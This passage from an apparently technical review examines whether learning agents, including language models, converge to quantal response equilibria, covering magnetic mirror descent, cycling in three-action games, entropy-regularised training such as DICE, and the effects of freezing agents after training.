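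Other results extend the class of games somewhat. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves that noisy fictitious play converges in zero-sum networks. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) covers network games that are close to zero-sum. In these games, Q-learning may only get near a QRE, and how near depends on how far the game is from zero-sum and how much the agents explore.

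### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a learning rule that looks more like the training of a modern AI system. At each step the new policy maximises its expected payoff minus two penalties. One penalty keeps it close to the previous policy, and the other pulls it towards a fixed policy called the magnet. Both are KL divergences. Write η for the step size, β for the strength of the magnet and m(j) for the magnet's probability of action j. The new probability of action j is then proportional to

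[p(j) × m(j)^(ηβ) × exp(ηu(j))]^(1/(1 + ηβ)),

where p(j) is its current probability. At a resting point the new probability equals the current one, and solving for it makes p(j) proportional to m(j) exp(u(j)/β). With a uniform magnet this is the logit response with λ = 1/β. With any other magnet it is the formula for training with a reference policy, except that u(j) now depends on an opponent who is learning too.

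The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players update at the same time. It requires β above zero and a step size η of at most β/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff in the matrix. The distance to the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, then shrinks by at least a factor of 1 + ηβ at every step. If L is 1 and β is 0.2, the distance is guaranteed to halve every 18 steps at the largest permitted step size. At β = 0.02, which makes the players ten times as precise, it is guaranteed to halve about every 1,700 steps. A closely related method with no magnet, in which both players take gradient steps simultaneously, cycles or diverges at any step size.

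The theorem also extends to games with successive moves, if the players update their whole plans, written in a particular mathematical form. Sokota and colleagues also tried applying the rule separately at each decision, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. It converged to agent QRE in their experiments, but they didn't prove that it must.

Developers of game-playing systems often want a Nash equilibrium but get a QRE instead. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for zero-sum games with hidden information, notes that its method ends at a QRE when the magnet is fixed and uniform, so a perfect opponent could still exploit the trained agent. Developers might reduce the magnet's strength over time, but no convergence results are known for this approach.

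### Games in which learners cycle

Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a game with three actions per player. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that the noisy version can also fail to converge in such games. In a simple example, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Row wins one point if the numbers match. Column wins one point if its number is one step ahead of Row's, with 1 counting as one step ahead of 3. Otherwise neither player scores.

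At every λ, the only QRE is for both players to choose each number a third of the time. If 1 were Row's most common choice, 2 would be Column's best action and so its most common choice, which would make 2 Row's most common choice as well. By the same reasoning, so would 3 and then 1 again, so all three must be equally common.

Whether learners stay at this equilibrium depends on their precision, λ. If Row leans slightly towards 1, Column leans towards 2, then Row leans towards 2, then Column leans towards 3, and so on. Each player's lean is λ/3 times the lean it responds to, and tracking these leans over time shows that they die out if λ is below 6 and grow if λ is above 6. The threshold is the same for softmax Q-learning and noisy fictitious play. Above it, the players cycle through the three numbers indefinitely, even though the QRE still exists and is unique.

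With Q-learning, each number would still come up about a third of the time over many cycles, so an analyst who only counts choices could mistake the cycle for the equilibrium. The order of play would reveal the cycle, because the analyst could predict each player's next choice fairly well from recent rounds. The two players' choices would also be correlated in the pooled data, even though the players share no prompt or signal.

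With three players, this kind of failure can happen even if each player has only two actions. Hofbauer and Sandholm cite a proof that noisy fictitious play doesn't converge in James Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies.

These cases suggest that an agent's λ may not rise steadily with experience until play is close to Nash equilibrium, even though experience should help the agent estimate payoffs more accurately. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) argues that in some games, logit responses lose their good convergence properties once λ exceeds a threshold. In the three-number game, agents whose λ rose above that threshold would disrupt the stable conditions they had been learning from.

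### QRE as a training target

Some researchers now design training so that it ends at a QRE. In logit QRE, each player maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy term. *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) lets each player replace that term with another smooth function of its own probabilities. This covers more than structural QRE does. Hofbauer and Sandholm had shown that every well-behaved distribution of payoff shocks corresponds to some such function, but that with four or more actions, some functions produce choices that no payoff shocks could.

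In the algorithm, each player repeatedly shifts its strategy slightly in the direction its recent payoffs favour. The players learn from a simulator that plays the game many times and reports noisy results, so they don't need to know each other's payoffs or reason about each other's behaviour. The convergence proof gives a finite-time rate, but only under assumptions that make the equilibrium unique. An earlier version, *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), tested games with up to 1,000 actions and reported that the method needed fewer iterations than existing ones in every case.

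*DICE* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2026) applies the idea to teams of language models. A team often has several workable conventions, such as dividing up a task or having everyone attempt it and then comparing answers, but it does badly if its members follow different ones. The paper adds an entropy term to each agent's objective, with a temperature that can vary by agent and situation. It proves that only one equilibrium remains if the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on each other.

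They illustrate this with two agents who earn 1 each if both choose the left convention, 0.7 each if both choose the right one, and nothing otherwise. There are three equilibria below a temperature of about 0.26 and only one above it. At that temperature, each agent in the remaining equilibrium chooses left about 97% of the time. The general theory guarantees a unique equilibrium only from a temperature of 0.425, where each agent chooses left about 85% of the time. Raising the temperature enough to leave a single convention therefore also makes the agents err more often.

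One version of the system, DICE-PC, leaves the language models unchanged and trains a small additional network. The network estimates the value of settings such as the sampling temperature and access to tools, and uses the logit formula to choose among them. Because the logit form is built in, the agents are in equilibrium to the extent that the estimates are accurate. The other version, DICE-FT, also fine-tunes the language models.

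DICE-PC, using three small Qwen3 models and a coordinator, averaged 81.2% on six reasoning and planning benchmarks when it could make eight attempts at each problem and select among them. Much of its lead over other systems comes from those attempts and from having three models. The same team with fixed settings scored 79.4%, and a single model allowed to generate as much text scored 77.9%. With one attempt per problem, DICE-PC beat the fixed team by 1.3 points.

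The entropy term mattered more in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Removing it cut the average score from 18.7 to 14.3. Quadrupling the temperatures, which strengthens the term, also lowered the score, to 15.4.

Hanabi is also the only benchmark where Xie and colleagues checked the uniqueness condition directly. They report that the lowest temperature exceeded the dependence measure by 0.074. This figure is hard to interpret because the default temperatures are 0.1 and 0.01, and if the lowest was 0.01, the dependence measure would have to be negative. For the larger benchmarks, they monitored how far the models drifted during training, which they acknowledge doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique.

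In the cooking game Overcooked, the fine-tuned teams did equally well with familiar and new partners, scoring 114.4 and 114.9, though teams trained this way might be expected to do worse with new ones. Teams that debated their moves without any such training also did no worse with new partners, so the result can't be credited to QRE.

### When the learning stops

The learning argument requires that the payoffs and opponents stay the same, that exploration continues at a constant temperature, and that training runs until play has settled. Any of these conditions can fail in deployment, because developers usually freeze an agent's policy, or at least its payoff estimates, before releasing it.

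Suppose Row and Column learn the game with a prize of 9 at T = 1 until they reach the QRE, where Row's estimates are 2.81 for heads and 0.69 for tails. The developers freeze both agents, and then the situation changes. The table compares the frozen agents' behavior with the QRE of the new situation.

| Change after training | Row heads, frozen | Column heads, frozen | Row heads, QRE | Column heads, QRE |
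|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Both temperatures cut to 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Row's prize cut to 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New Column, trained elsewhere at T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

In every case the agents still apply the logit formula to their estimates, but those estimates do not equal the actual expected payoffs. After the cut in temperature, for example, Column plays heads only 2% of the time, so heads is worth about 0.17 to Row and tails 0.98. Row's frozen estimate is still more than 2 higher for heads than for tails, and at the lower temperature Row almost always plays heads. An operator who lowered the temperature to reduce mistakes would therefore make Row choose the worse action nearly always, instead of 11% of the time.

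Stopping training too early causes the same problem, even if nothing changes afterward. If the developers had trained both agents at T = 0.2 and frozen them after the nineteenth update, Row would permanently play heads 41% of the time, instead of the 70% it plays in the QRE.

If only one player keeps learning, the pair may not reach a QRE. A new Column that learns at T = 1 against the frozen Row settles on playing heads 31% of the time, which returns the pair to the original QRE. But if the new Column learns at T = 0.2, it settles on playing heads 2% of the time, and Row keeps playing heads 89% of the time even though tails now has the higher expected payoff.

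### Why ordinary language-model training is different

Language models do most of their training without playing against the opponents they will eventually meet. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and reward training mostly scores its answers to questions or its success at tasks such as programming. When the training does include another party, such as a simulated customer, the model learns which actions earn high reward against that party.

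Suppose two developers separately train Row and Column for the game with a prize of 9, each against a simulated opponent that tosses a fair coin. Both use a penalty of β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. Row learns to play heads 98% of the time, while Column, whose two actions have the same expected payoff against the coin, stays at 50%. When the two meet, each plays a logit response to its training partner rather than to the other. In the QRE, Row would play heads 89% of the time and Column 31%. Training them on more varied opponents wouldn't solve this by itself, because a policy that can't tell its opponents apart learns to respond to their average.

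A frozen language model can still learn within a conversation. If its prompt includes the results of earlier rounds, it can count the opponent's choices as a fictitious player does, and the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested formed fairly accurate estimates from such records. However, the opponents in those tests played with fixed probabilities, while the convergence theorems concern players who are all learning at once. Logit QRE fit poorly to the decisions that Zhao and colleagues collected to test correlated QRE, but this isn't evidence against learning, because those models had no earlier rounds to learn from.

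Another difficulty in long repeated games is that the learners in these theorems respond only to current payoffs, while language models may well consider how their choices will affect the opponent's later play. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated in most rounds, whereas a softmax Q-learner of the kind described above would come to defect more often than not. To test whether two language models learn their way to a QRE, an experimenter could change each model's opponent every round while showing it the results of all its previous games. Each model could then learn from experience but would have no reason to try to influence an opponent's later play.

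Developers could also supply the missing step slowly, by retraining each new version of a model on the results of its predecessor's games. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that the equations behind noisy fictitious play also describe large populations whose members occasionally revise their behaviour, and successive versions of many companies' agents might form such a population. The argument would apply only if the training reward came from the payoffs in those games and each version behaved only slightly differently from the last. A release that behaves very differently from its predecessor is more like a learner with η close to 1, which never settles in the matching pennies game at λ = 5.
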